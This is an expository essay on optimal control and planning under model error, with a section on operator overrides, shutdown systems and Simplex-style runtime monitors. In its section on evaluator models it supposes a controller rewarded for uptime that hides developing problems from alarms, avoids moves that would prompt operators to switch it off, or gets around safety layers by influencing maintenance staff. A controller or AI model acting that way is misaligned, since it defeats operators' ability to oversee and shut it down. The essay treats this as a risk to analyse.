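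With a coefficient of $a$, full cooling can hold any state up to $1/(a-1)$, which is 2 for $a=1.5$ and about 1.67 for $a=1.6$. Designers who know only that the coefficient is between 1.5 and 1.6 have to use the lower limit, 1.67. If the true value is 1.5, they give up a sixth of the range. This loss is called the *price of robustness*, and it grows with the uncertainty. Allowing for coefficients up to 2 would cut the limit to 1.

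### Why the winning estimate is too high

Suppose a planner compares two plans, each worth 10. The estimate for each plan is either 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability, so it is right on average, and the two errors are independent. The planner picks the plan with the higher estimate, which is 12 unless both estimates are low, and both are low a quarter of the time. The chosen plan's estimate therefore averages $0.75\times 12+0.25\times 8=11$, which is 1 more than the plan is worth.

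Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name and showed that it needs no bias in the estimates. Let $V_i$ be the estimated value of option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. If $i^*$ is the option with the highest estimate and $j$ is the one that is truly best, then $V_{i^*}\ge V_j$ and $\mu_{i^*}\le\mu_j$, so

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_j-\mu_j.$$

The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

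If the options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with ten, and nearly 5 with a million, provided the estimates are independent. The effect shrinks when some options are clearly better than others, though less than first published. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. The effect also shrinks when the estimates share their errors. If both estimates in the two-plan example always erred in the same direction, the planner would expect 10 on average and get 10. A solver's estimates all come from the same model, so they share many of their errors, and the figure for a million independent estimates is probably far too high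 for most solvers.

Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with what the planner knew beforehand. Suppose plans of this kind are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Only a fifth of the variance in the estimates then comes from real differences between plans, so the planner should lower an estimate of 14 to 10.8. When all the estimates are equally reliable, this changes what the planner expects but not which plan ranks first. When some are less reliable than others, it shifts the choice towards plans that people understand better. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the planner should get these probability distributions. A company that has drilled hundreds of oil wells can get them from its records, but nobody has such records for the first system of its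 kind.

### Optimal plans that small data errors break

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how often this kind of fragility occurs in ordinary planning problems. They used 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard collection of test problems. They solved each problem as written, then randomly changed untidy coefficients, such as 8.598819, by up to 0.01% and checked whether the solution still satisfied the constraints. Such a coefficient is probably a measurement or a forecast, so nobody knows it to seven digits. They left coefficients such as 1 unchanged because these probably reflect the structure of the problem.

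*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) reports that in 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal solution now broke some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side, and in six of those by more than 100%. The preface examines one constraint from a problem called PILOT4, which requires a certain sum to be at least 23.4. At the optimum, the sum consists of one positive term of about 104,958 and several negative terms that add up to about 104,935, so it meets the requirement exactly. In the worst case, where every error pushes the sum down, an error of 0.1% in the negative terms comes to 105, which is four and a half times the 23.4 required. With independent random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution still broke the constraint half the time, and in 18% of trials it fell short by more than 150% of the requirement.

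*Robust optimization* deals with this by requiring every constraint to hold for all data in an *uncertainty set* that the planner chooses. The paint factory from the previous section shows the method. Its best plan was 3 tonnes of exterior paint and 1 of interior, which uses up all 6 kilograms of pigment. Suppose either paint may need up to 10% more pigment than the recipe lists. The pigment constraint $x+3y\le 6$ becomes

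$$1.1x+3.3y\le 6,$$

and the best plan is now 3 tonnes of exterior paint and 0.82 of interior. Profit falls from 11 to 10.64, or by about 3%. The problem is still a linear program, so it still comes with a certificate, which now covers every recipe in the set.

Protection worsened the objective less for the NETLIB problems. With errors of 0.1%, the loss was never more than 1%. With errors of 1%, 27 of the problems had solutions that could fail badly, and protecting them sometimes worsened the objective by as much as 10%. The test shows that an optimal solution can be useless at a level of error no factory could avoid, and that preventing this often worsens the objective only slightly. It doesn't show that 13 real plans went wrong, because Ben-Tal and Nemirovski guessed which numbers were uncertain from how they looked, and the people who used these plans may have had reserves that the problem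 left out.

*Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) gives a more extreme case. An antenna consists of 40 rings, and the designer chooses how strongly to amplify each one. The antenna should have a sensitivity between 0.9 and 1 in the directions of interest and as little as possible elsewhere. With exact amplifications, the optimal design kept the unwanted sensitivity down to 0.018. Random errors of up to 0.1% in the amplifications raised it to between 97 and 536, which made the antenna useless. A robust design had an unwanted sensitivity of 0.065 with exact amplifications and stayed near that even with errors of 2%.

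That design assumed that the errors were random and independent, so they would partly cancel. A second robust design, which allowed for all the errors being as harmful as possible at once, reached only 0.110. It passed the same tests, so the extra caution added little here. That caution would have been useful if the errors had a common cause, such as a drifting power supply.

The choice of uncertainty set therefore matters a great deal, and people must make it. Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the true data lie inside the set. They prefer a set to a probability distribution partly because planners seldom have enough observations to know the distribution. They also argue that even a correct probability may mean little to someone who faces the risk only once, such as a person with a single pension.

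### Optimal feedback with no safety margin

Control engineers hoped for a while that optimal controllers would also be robust, and they had some reason to. If sensors measure the whole state, a controller that minimizes the usual quadratic cost has guaranteed stability margins, which follow from Kalman's 1964 result on the return difference. For a linear plant in continuous time, the loop stays stable as long as the actuator (the valve or motor that carries out the input) is more than half as strong as the model assumes, with no upper limit.

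Most plants have states that no sensor measures. The standard solution was to estimate them with a *Kalman filter*, which combines the model's predictions with noisy measurements, and to feed the estimates to the optimal controller. This combination is called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. It is the best possible controller if the plant matches the model.

In 1978 John Doyle, a control theorist, asked what margins an LQG regulator guarantees, and showed with a counterexample that it guarantees none. His plant has two states, one input and one measurement. Let $m$ be the true strength of the actuator divided by its strength in the model, $q$ the weight on the state in the objective, and $\sigma$ the strength of the random disturbances. The loop can be stable only if

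$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}\;<\;m\;<\;1+\frac{1}{df},\qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\quad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

With $q=\sigma=1$, the upper bound implies that the loop is unstable if the actuator is more than 5.6% stronger than in the model. The lower bound is looser than the real limit, and the loop becomes unstable once the actuator is about 8% too weak. With both at 10,000, an actuator that is 0.01% too strong makes the loop unstable. The filter uses the model to estimate the state it cannot measure, and the product $df$ indicates how strongly the loop amplifies any error in that model. Raising $q$ and $\sigma$ makes the controller in this example more sensitive, although designers at the time often raised them because they believed it made a controller less sensitive.

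Doyle built this plant as a counterexample, and many LQG regulators have comfortable margins. But after his result, designers had to check each regulator's margins. He suggested designing the filter as if the plant had extra noise, so that the filter would rely less on the model. Adding the noise at the actuator restores good margins for many plants.

In *robust control*, developed largely in the 1980s, the designer states how wrong the model may be, for instance that an actuator may be up to 20% too weak or too strong, and looks for a single controller that stabilizes every plant in that range. For example, near a target of zero, where the reactor's input limits don't matter, the optimal controller for $Q=R=1$ is about $u=-1.09x$. It keeps the reactor stable for any true coefficient from 1.5 up to 2.09. The controller $u=-1.5x$ keeps it stable up to 2.5, but if the model is exactly right,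 this controller scores 24% worse on the objective because it uses more effort than is optimal.

### Planning a tube instead of a path

Robust versions of model predictive control have to plan several steps ahead without knowing what the disturbances will be. In the reactor with a coefficient of 1.5, stray heat of up to 0.1 per step and a safe limit of 1.8, suppose the controller fixed all its inputs in advance. The gap between plan and reality could then grow from 0.1 after one step to 0.25 after two, 0.48 after three and 3.2 after seven. That is more than the distance from zero to the vessel's limit, so no such seven-step plan could pass a safety check.

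This is far too pessimistic, because the controller will take new measurements along the way. Tube-based predictive control includes those future corrections in the plan. In its usual form, which *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (2021) describes, the input has two parts:

$$u=v+K(x-z).$$

Here $z$ is the state the plant would have without disturbances, $v$ is the planned input, and $K(x-z)$ corrects for the gap between the actual state $x$ and the planned one. With $K=-1.5$, the correction cancels the whole gap at each step, so only the newest disturbance remains. The actual state then stays within 0.1 of the plan, in a band called the *tube*.

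The solver still plans a single path, but with tighter limits. Corrections can take up to 0.15 units of heating or cooling, so the plan may use only 0.85 of the 1.0 available, which is enough to hold states up to 1.7. The actual state can be 0.1 higher than planned, which gives a limit of 1.8, the same as in the reachability analysis.

Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, use a more flexible correction rule that makes the tube narrower, and prove that the plant never leaves it. Their solver needs only slightly more computation than one that ignores disturbances, but the plan must stay within tighter limits to leave room for corrections. In their two-state example, the corrections can take up to 0.88 of the 2.4 units of input, which leaves less than two-thirds for the plan. The guarantee is also weaker than in the case without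 disturbances. The plant settles only into a small region around its target, because new disturbances keep pushing it away.

A tube can also cover a wrong coefficient if the designer treats the error as a disturbance. If the true coefficient may be 1.6, the model's prediction is off by up to $0.1x$ per step. If the designer assumes the error can always reach its maximum over the permitted range, 0.3 at $x=3$, the safe limit is 1.4. Accounting for the fact that the error shrinks with $x$ raises the limit to the 1.67 found earlier. The reactor and the uncertainty are the same in both cases, so the limits differ only because one description of the error is more careful.

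### How measurement makes up for a crude model

All this makes it surprising that thousands of refinery controllers have worked with models fitted in a week or two of tests. The main reason is feedback. Suppose the reactor's target is 1.0, the model has a coefficient of 1.5, and the true one is 1.6. According to the model, an input of −0.5 holds the reactor at its target. If the operators set that input once and never look again, the state goes

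$$1.10,\;\;1.26,\;\;1.52,\;\;1.93,\;\;2.58,\;\;3.63,$$

and the vessel overheats on the sixth step. Now let a controller with the same wrong model measure the state at every step, and choose the input that should bring it to 1.0 on the next. The states are 1.10, 1.11 and 1.11, and they stay there. The same error that wrecks the vessel under a fixed plan leaves it slightly too warm under feedback.

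Industrial controllers also remove the remaining error. Most of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey compare each measurement with its predicted value and add the difference to later predictions. With this addition, the reactor's successive readings are 1.10, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00, so the controller reaches this target without anyone correcting the model's coefficient.

Feedback needs a timely measurement of the relevant quantity and enough reserve power to act on it. At 2.0 the reactor had the measurement but too little power. Doyle's plant had no direct measurement of part of its state. A bridge or an antenna may get no correction once it is built, which is why Ben-Tal and Nemirovski took so many of their examples from structures and devices. Plans in operations research can be revised, but some only after a long time. The paint factory can solve its problem again next week with new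 pigment figures, but a school timetable runs for a year, and a transit network may run for decades before its faults are clear. Feedback also can't correct a wrong objective, so a controller given the wrong target temperature will still hold it accurately.

### Models that age and models that learn

As a plant runs, heat exchangers get dirty, catalysts lose activity and valves wear, but the model usually stays as it was when engineers installed the controller. At first, feedback hides the change. If the reactor's coefficient creeps from 1.5 to 1.6 over a year, the controller still holds the temperature at 1.0, and the only sign of the change is that the cooling has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. The trouble starts when somebody raises the target to 2.0, relying on a proof made for the old coefficient.

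In a plant with many inputs, an outdated model tends to cause trouble sooner. If it is wrong about how the inputs interact, the controller may open one valve to undo what it has just done with another. A common response is to slow the controller down or narrow the range of inputs it may use. The controller then stays on but earns less than it did when new, and a count of installed controllers, like the one Qin and Badgwell collected, doesn't show the difference. A lasting repair requires testing the plant again and fitting a new model. The controller in the Swiss house refitted its model every hour, but that is harder in a plant that runs steadily, because it is hard to measure an input's effect when the input hardly changes.

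Researchers are now trying to bound the errors of models learned from data. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) considers predictive controllers that use a neural network as the plant model, and treats the mismatch between model and plant as an unknown but bounded output error. Whether the controller can find any permitted plan then depends mainly on how conservative the bound is, as it did for the reactor with limits of 1.4 and 1.67.

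In *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026) measure the mismatch relative to the size of the state and input, so the model must be exact at the target but can be less accurate further away. They prove that if the mismatch is small enough, a controller designed on the model also stabilizes the real plant, at a cost close to the optimum. Earlier bounds of this kind generally got worse as the horizon grew and failed for an infinite one, while theirs hold for any horizon. They also point to a learning method that, for a broad class of plants, can make the mismatch arbitrarily small on a bounded region, given enough data there.

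The bounds are still very conservative. For the reactor with $Q=R=1$, an infinite horizon and no input limits, the formula guarantees stability for errors in the coefficient of up to about 0.002. The controller, the same $u=-1.09x$ as before, actually tolerates an error of 0.59. Much of the gap arises because the formula has to cover every nonlinear plant that shares a few constants with this one. But an engineer who accepted only proven margins would reject this controller if the error might exceed 0.002, even though it tolerates an error almost 300 times larger.

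*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) puts a tube around a controller that learns by trial and error. The safety of the result depends on the assumption that the tube contains everything the real system might do. For a learned model, this assumption is most doubtful where data are scarce, and optimization can easily lead there because the model may badly overrate plans that pass through such regions. Designers can add a constraint that keeps every plan within the region the data cover, but this also rules out any better plans outside it.

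## Operators, overrides and separate safety layers

Every guarantee described so far depends on the plant staying close to its model. In real plants, blowers fail, sensors stick, and operators type 99 when they mean 9. Companies therefore don't rely on the optimizer for safety. An operator can switch the optimizer off, and a separate shutdown system can stop the plant whatever either of them is doing.

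### How operators supervise the controller

When an operator switches off model predictive control (MPC), the simple PID loops below it keep running, and the operator sets their targets by hand. *Optimization of Continuous Steel Annealing Operations Using Model Predictive Control* (Jagnade, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a furnace at Tata Steel in India that works this way. The controller changes only the three furnace temperatures that operators used to set, so operators can compare its planned moves with their own experience. The safety interlocks on the burners remain in place beneath the controller.

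Operators can also intervene without switching the controller off, by tightening the limits on a variable or dropping the variable altogether. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) studies this on a refinery column whose controller handles 47 variables. Operators tighten limits to calm part of the process during a disturbance, and should restore them afterwards. If they forget, the plant earns less, perhaps without anyone noticing. The paper's software ranks the limits by their multipliers, the same prices used to certify the paint factory's plan. In 48 hours of data, it identified three tightened limits to restore. Operators had restored one of them after 12 hours, and the paper recommends a closer look at the other two.

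Over time, such changes can disable an optimizer that is still running. In *Switching off*, the control consultant Howard Boder recalls being called to a refinery where the optimizer had been off for a long time. The operators had gradually narrowed so many limits that it could no longer optimize anything. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with these controllers. Each change may have been sensible when an operator made it, but its effects are hard to foresee. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues show in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* that one new limit can reverse the direction in which the optimizer moves an input. An operator who narrows a temperature range might then see the controller cut the feed rate.

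A few sites lock most of the limits, so operators can do little except switch the controller on or off. Boder sees an advantage in this, because engineers have to deal with the problem when the controller is off. But locking the limits also takes useful tools away from good operators, and most plants let operators adjust them.

Sometimes operators have to give a controller false information to keep the plant safe. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, saw this on visits to more than five refineries. In one unit, a simple loop responds to a falling temperature by adding hot catalyst. This works as long as the air supply is constant. When a blower failed and the unit lost half its air, the temperature fell, but adding more catalyst would have cooled the unit further. Under the official procedure, the operator entered a falsely low temperature target so that the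 loop would not add more catalyst. This required the operator to understand the loop well.

Few figures on use have been published. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) gives average uptimes of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants. Tata's controller ran its furnace about 85% of the time in a typical month of 2023. Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress* reports that each operator at one chemical plant in 2013 switched between automatic and manual about 65 times a day, compared with about 40 at similar plants. That count isn't specific to MPC.

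Uptime is a poor measure of what a controller contributes. Dhaliwal points out in *Making APC Work* that a controller can be online and deliver little, and one with all its limits pinched, leaving it almost no room to adjust the process, would still count as on. Uptime figures also don't measure how often operators were right to step in.

### What operators couldn't see

In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed what operators of model predictive controllers need to know and decide. They found that the displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor the controller, diagnose its problems or adjust it.

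MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* uses the study as a teaching case and reproduces some of the screens. The refinery controller adjusted 6 to 8 inputs to keep 20 to 30 outputs within limits, with 2 or 3 measured disturbances. The page for a single temperature showed its present value, predicted value and limits among more than two dozen other fields. A separate page had a matrix showing how strongly each input affected each output. To work out why a valve was closing, an operator had to combine information from such pages.

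The redesign drew each variable as a small picture that showed its present value against the operator's limits and the engineers' hard limits. A symbol showed whether the optimizer's objective was to raise the variable, lower it or return it to a resting value, so operators could see part of the objective as well as the state of the plant. An overview screen added alerts and recent trends. Guerlain and colleagues concluded that a better interface can improve people's understanding of how the automation works, but Elnawawi and colleagues found the old problems still common in industry two decades later. They describe one controller, at a refinery in British Columbia, with 108 variables.

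A controller's move can look wrong to an operator even when the display is clear. In *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues give the example of a paper machine where two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at two points. After a disturbance, the second pressure reaches its limit. The controller then lets the first moisture reading fall below its target because this brings the second closer to its own. An operator used to separate loops would see this as an overreaction. Operators who don't understand such moves may switch the controller off, possibly for the rest of the shift. Forbes and colleagues also warn of operators who do the opposite, leaving everything to the controller and blaming it for every problem.

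### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better displays would not be enough. She described designers who consider operators unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. This leaves the operators with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including the hardest cases. They must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

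Taking over manually requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. They do so without preparation, whereas operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

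Operators also find it hard to monitor an automated system. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is to relying on the operator's judgement. A computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check each one as it is made. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should be final. The auditors of the imaginary transit system faced much the same difficulty, though here it arises even when the machine isn't optimizing for anyone's approval.

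Feedback adds to the problem because it can hide a developing fault, as it did in the ageing reactor. Krebsbach and Musliner observed that when one of the optimizer's assumptions failed, operators usually switched the optimizer off and took over a plant that was already close to its limits. Control Global's *APC* similarly objects that one large MPC is either on or off, whereas older layered controls let operators fall back one level at a time.

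Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's experiments. The evidence that operators' skills fade under MPC is mostly testimony. For example, an engineer in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the inputs. Tata had a more encouraging experience, with operators gaining time for analysis and improvements. Their earlier attempts to run the furnace by hand near its upper temperature limits had often shut it down.

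*The ironies of human factors* (2025) disputes the designers' low opinion of operators, arguing that variation in how people work is an asset and that procedures and automation would rarely succeed without it. Evidence from refineries is mixed, and some of it shows variation causing harm. Krebsbach and Musliner describe operators who were told to close a valve gradually over half an hour but closed it in two large steps, then spent hours stabilizing the plant.

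Bainbridge suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. She also suggested that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if other methods would work better. Designers have adopted some of these remedies, particularly simulators and alarms, but high-fidelity simulators are expensive. *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a review of her paper and later research, is subtitled "Still Unresolved After All These Years".

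Bainbridge didn't think any operator could help with failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that a plant where such failures can happen needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Shutdown systems with their own sensors

Process companies organize that automatic response under IEC 61511, an international standard first published in 2003. Engineers think of a plant as having layers of protection. The control system comes first, followed by alarms that call the operator, an automatic shutdown system, relief valves that release excess pressure, and walls that contain a spill.

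The shutdown system normally has its own sensors, computer and valves. It follows simple rules, such as cutting off the feed if two of three temperature sensors read above a set point. It needs no information about the optimizer's objective.

The layers are valuable because their failure probabilities multiply, provided they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control system lets the temperature run away once in ten years. The operator misses the alarm one time in 10, the shutdown system fails one time in 100, and so does the relief valve. An accident then happens with a frequency of

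$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.01\times 0.01 = 10^{-6}\ \text{per year},$$

or once in a million years. Now suppose that the runaway began with a faulty sensor, and that the alarm and the shutdown system both read the same sensor. Neither reacts, and only the relief valve is left. The frequency rises to $0.1\times 0.01=10^{-3}$, a thousand times higher, although every component is as reliable as before.

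Under IEC 61511, a designer may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than about once in eleven years, unless the company builds and maintains it to the standard for safety systems. This limit applies however good the optimizer's record is. The standard therefore relies on a much smaller safety system that engineers can test, and requires no proof about the optimizer.

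Operators have to test a separate safety layer to know that it still works. In December 2005, a level gauge stuck at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London while a tank was filling with petrol. The tank had an independent switch that should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The people on site didn't know that the gauge and the switch had both failed. The petrol overflowed, and the explosion injured 43 people.

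### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

A plant that is safe when off can be shut down, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so its backup must be another controller. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a general design for this kind of backup, which he called Simplex.

He introduced the idea with a student who has to write a sorting program. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one earns a B, and a wrong one fails. The student is certain that his slow program is correct but isn't certain about his fast one. So he runs the fast program first and gives its output to the slow one. If the fast program worked, the slow one receives a sorted list and finishes quickly. If it didn't, the slow one sorts the list anyway. The student must also make sure that the fast program can only rearrange the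 entries, since sorting can't restore a deleted one.

The design for a physical plant has four steps, which the reactor can illustrate. The reactor obeys $x_{\text{next}}=1.5x+u$, with $u$ between −1 and 1, and its vessel fails when $x$ exceeds 3.

1. Engineers build a simple backup controller that they can verify. Here it applies $u=-x$, or full cooling or heating when that formula asks for more than the equipment can deliver.
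2. They calculate the *recovery region*, the states from which the backup keeps the plant within its limits. For the reactor it runs from −2 to 2. For larger plants, Sha used a Lyapunov function to find a region that the backup never leaves.
3. A monitor reads the state at every step and decides whether the main controller may continue. The main controller might do anything before the next reading, including heat at full power. The monitor therefore has to act while $1.5x+1$ is still at most 2, which means by the time $x$ reaches 0.67.
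4. When the state reaches that threshold, the monitor hands control to the backup, which brings the plant back towards the middle. The main controller can then try again.

The guarantee holds even if the main controller is badly programmed or impossible to analyse. It depends on the plant model, the backup controller, the monitor and the switch, and on the main controller being unable to tamper with them. Sha pointed to the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

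The main controller may use only the range up to 0.67, although the backup could rescue the reactor from anywhere up to 2. A monitor that also checks the proposed input, as a safety filter does, can allow far more. For example, it can allow an input of −0.85 at 1.9, because that leads to exactly 2.0, where the backup can still rescue the reactor.

### Certifying recovery before each move

Proving in advance that the backup is safe is often the hard part. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2022), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace that proof with a check at every step. The main controller computes one input, and the backup computes a sequence of inputs to follow it. A checker simulates them together. If the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a state where it can remain safe, the system applies the main controller's input and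 stores the backup's sequence. Otherwise, it applies the next input from the sequence it stored earlier.

Suppose the reactor is at 1.0, and engineers already know how to hold it anywhere between −1 and 1. The main controller proposes an input of 0.3, which would take the reactor to 1.8. The backup proposes four steps of full cooling from there, which would bring it down through 1.70, 1.55 and 1.33 to 0.99. The check succeeds, so the reactor goes to 1.8. The main controller then proposes no cooling, which would lead to 2.7. From there, even full cooling would take the reactor up to 3.05, so the check fails and the system applies the first step of the stored backup plan.

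If the backup had returned a meaningless result at that point, nothing would have changed, because the stored sequence had already passed its check. A faulty backup can reduce performance but can't make the system unsafe, so engineers can use a neural network or MPC as the backup too. The reasoning is the same as for recursive feasibility. Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation, including on groups of F-16s whose neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, and the aircraft didn't collide.

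The checker's plant model still has to be right. If the reactor's true coefficient is 1.6, the four steps of full cooling that the checker certified as a rescue end at 3.20 and destroy the vessel.

### A backup for the pilot

The pilot is the unverified main controller in the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed the system because pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground, usually after losing consciousness in a hard turn or losing track of their height. According to Lockheed Martin, such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

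The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the computer flies the manoeuvre and then returns control. The pilot can override the computer.

The designers set three requirements, in order of priority: the system must do no harm, it must not impede the pilot, and it must prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive at the ground, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

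The second requirement depends on timing. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second descends 125 metres every second. Pulling up at about five times the force of gravity loses roughly 210 metres of height, ignoring the time it takes to roll upright. A system that acted two seconds early would interrupt the pilot 250 metres higher than necessary. In flight tests, pilots dived towards terrain and showed how late they were willing to pull up. The engineers then set the system to act after that moment but before the last one at which the aircraft could still recover. They therefore built the pilots' judgement into the design as a threshold, which was fixed before the system went into service.

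The Air Force began fielding the system in 2014. In 2016 it released a recording of a student pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His aircraft dived towards the ground until the computer pulled it up. An unconscious pilot can't pull out of a dive, so it is hard to credit the recovery to anything else. By the summer of 2019, Lockheed Martin had counted eight pilots saved in seven incidents, and more have been saved since. That count doesn't show how many crashes the system failed to prevent.

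### What the missing evaluator model contributes

The physical protection in these examples comes from separate sensors, a simple backup and a check that the main controller can't influence. It depends little on whether the controller has a model of its evaluator. Sha's guarantee would be just as valid if the main controller were a neural network trained entirely on human approval, and a temperature trip works the same way whatever caused the heat. The F-16 is the clearest example, because the system protects the aircraft even though the pilot has an excellent model of what commanders and other pilots think.

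An evaluator model could matter for that last condition. A refinery optimizer affects the world only through its targets, and it has no representation of the technician who could disable the shutdown system. People do, and in 2017 hackers installed malicious software in the shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. When engineers calculate how independent safety layers are, they usually consider stuck valves and broken sensors, not something that searches for a way around the layers. A controller that could predict and influence the maintenance staff would have a way around them that Sha's proof doesn't cover.

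The operator's override depends more directly on what the controller contains. Suppose a company rewarded its controller for staying switched on and gave it a model of what makes operators switch it off. The controller might then avoid moves that look strange, such as the correct trade-off on the paper machine, or keep a developing problem from triggering alarms for as long as possible. Its uptime would rise, but would be even weaker evidence of good performance than it is now. With today's controllers, an operator's decision to leave MPC on is weak evidence that it is working well, but the solver hasn't searched for ways to bring that decision about. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument applies here almost unchanged.

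The operators in Guerlain's study struggled with controllers that had no model of them, so leaving out the evaluator model isn't enough to make an override effective. Some engineers now want to help operators with a language model. Pershing, Stone and colleagues (2026) propose one that turns requests such as "avoid overshoot" into MPC settings for drug manufacturing. The language model brings a great deal of information about people into the control room, but the solver still receives only numbers that an engineer can inspect.

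Plants usually combine a solver without an evaluator model, an operator with an off switch, and a separate shutdown system, so the industrial record can't show how much each contributes to safety. Nobody has run refineries with each one removed in turn to compare accident rates.

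## Where control and planning do model people

Control engineers and planners sometimes model people, though refinery solvers have no model of the operators who can switch them off. During the Second World War, gunners aimed anti-aircraft guns by hand, and engineers needed to know how well a person could follow a moving target. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) traces the mathematical study of people as controllers to this period. Engineers and planners have since modelled pilots, drivers and airline passengers, among others. Most of these are behaviour models, which predict what people will do to the system being controlled.

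### A pilot as a gain and a delay

The American engineer Duane McRuer proposed a mathematical model of the human operator in 1959. *Fractional Order Modeling of Human Operator Behavior with Second Order Controlled Plant* (2016) describes the model as a formula for the predictable part of the operator's response plus a "remnant" for the rest. In 1965, McRuer published experiments that supported such models.

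In a typical experiment, a person watches an error on a screen, such as the gap between an aircraft's pitch and the desired one, and moves a stick to remove it. People adapt to the machine. If it responds slowly, they act earlier, and if it responds at once, they smooth their movements. The pilot and aircraft together therefore behave in much the same way across many different aircraft. McRuer's *crossover model* describes the pair with two numbers. For a fixed target, the error $e$ changes at the rate

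$$\dot e(t)=-\omega_c\,e(t-\tau).$$

The pair corrects the error in proportion to its size $\tau$ seconds ago. The *crossover frequency* $\omega_c$ measures how strongly they correct it. The delay $\tau$ includes the pilot's reaction time and any lag in the controls. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) notes that the model applies only to frequencies around $\omega_c$.

The error dies away only if $\omega_c\tau$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. Suppose $\omega_c$ is 4 per second and the delay $\tau$ is 0.3 seconds. The product is 1.2, so the aircraft swings around its target but settles. If a new flight computer adds 0.1 seconds of delay, the product becomes 1.6 and each swing is larger than the last, although the pilot is flying as before. Engineers can find this problem by calculation before anyone flies the aircraft.

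A real pilot might notice the swings and correct more gently, but the equation has no term for that. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) calls the crossover model a simple fixed representation, suited to machines that don't change, and proposes a model of a pilot who adapts to a controller that also adapts. Designers use both kinds of model to test a controller in simulation, so the pilot model need not be installed on the aircraft.

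### The 737 MAX and pilots who react at once

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on a simpler assumption about pilots. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a surface on the tail. A high reading from a single sensor was enough to trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

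A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

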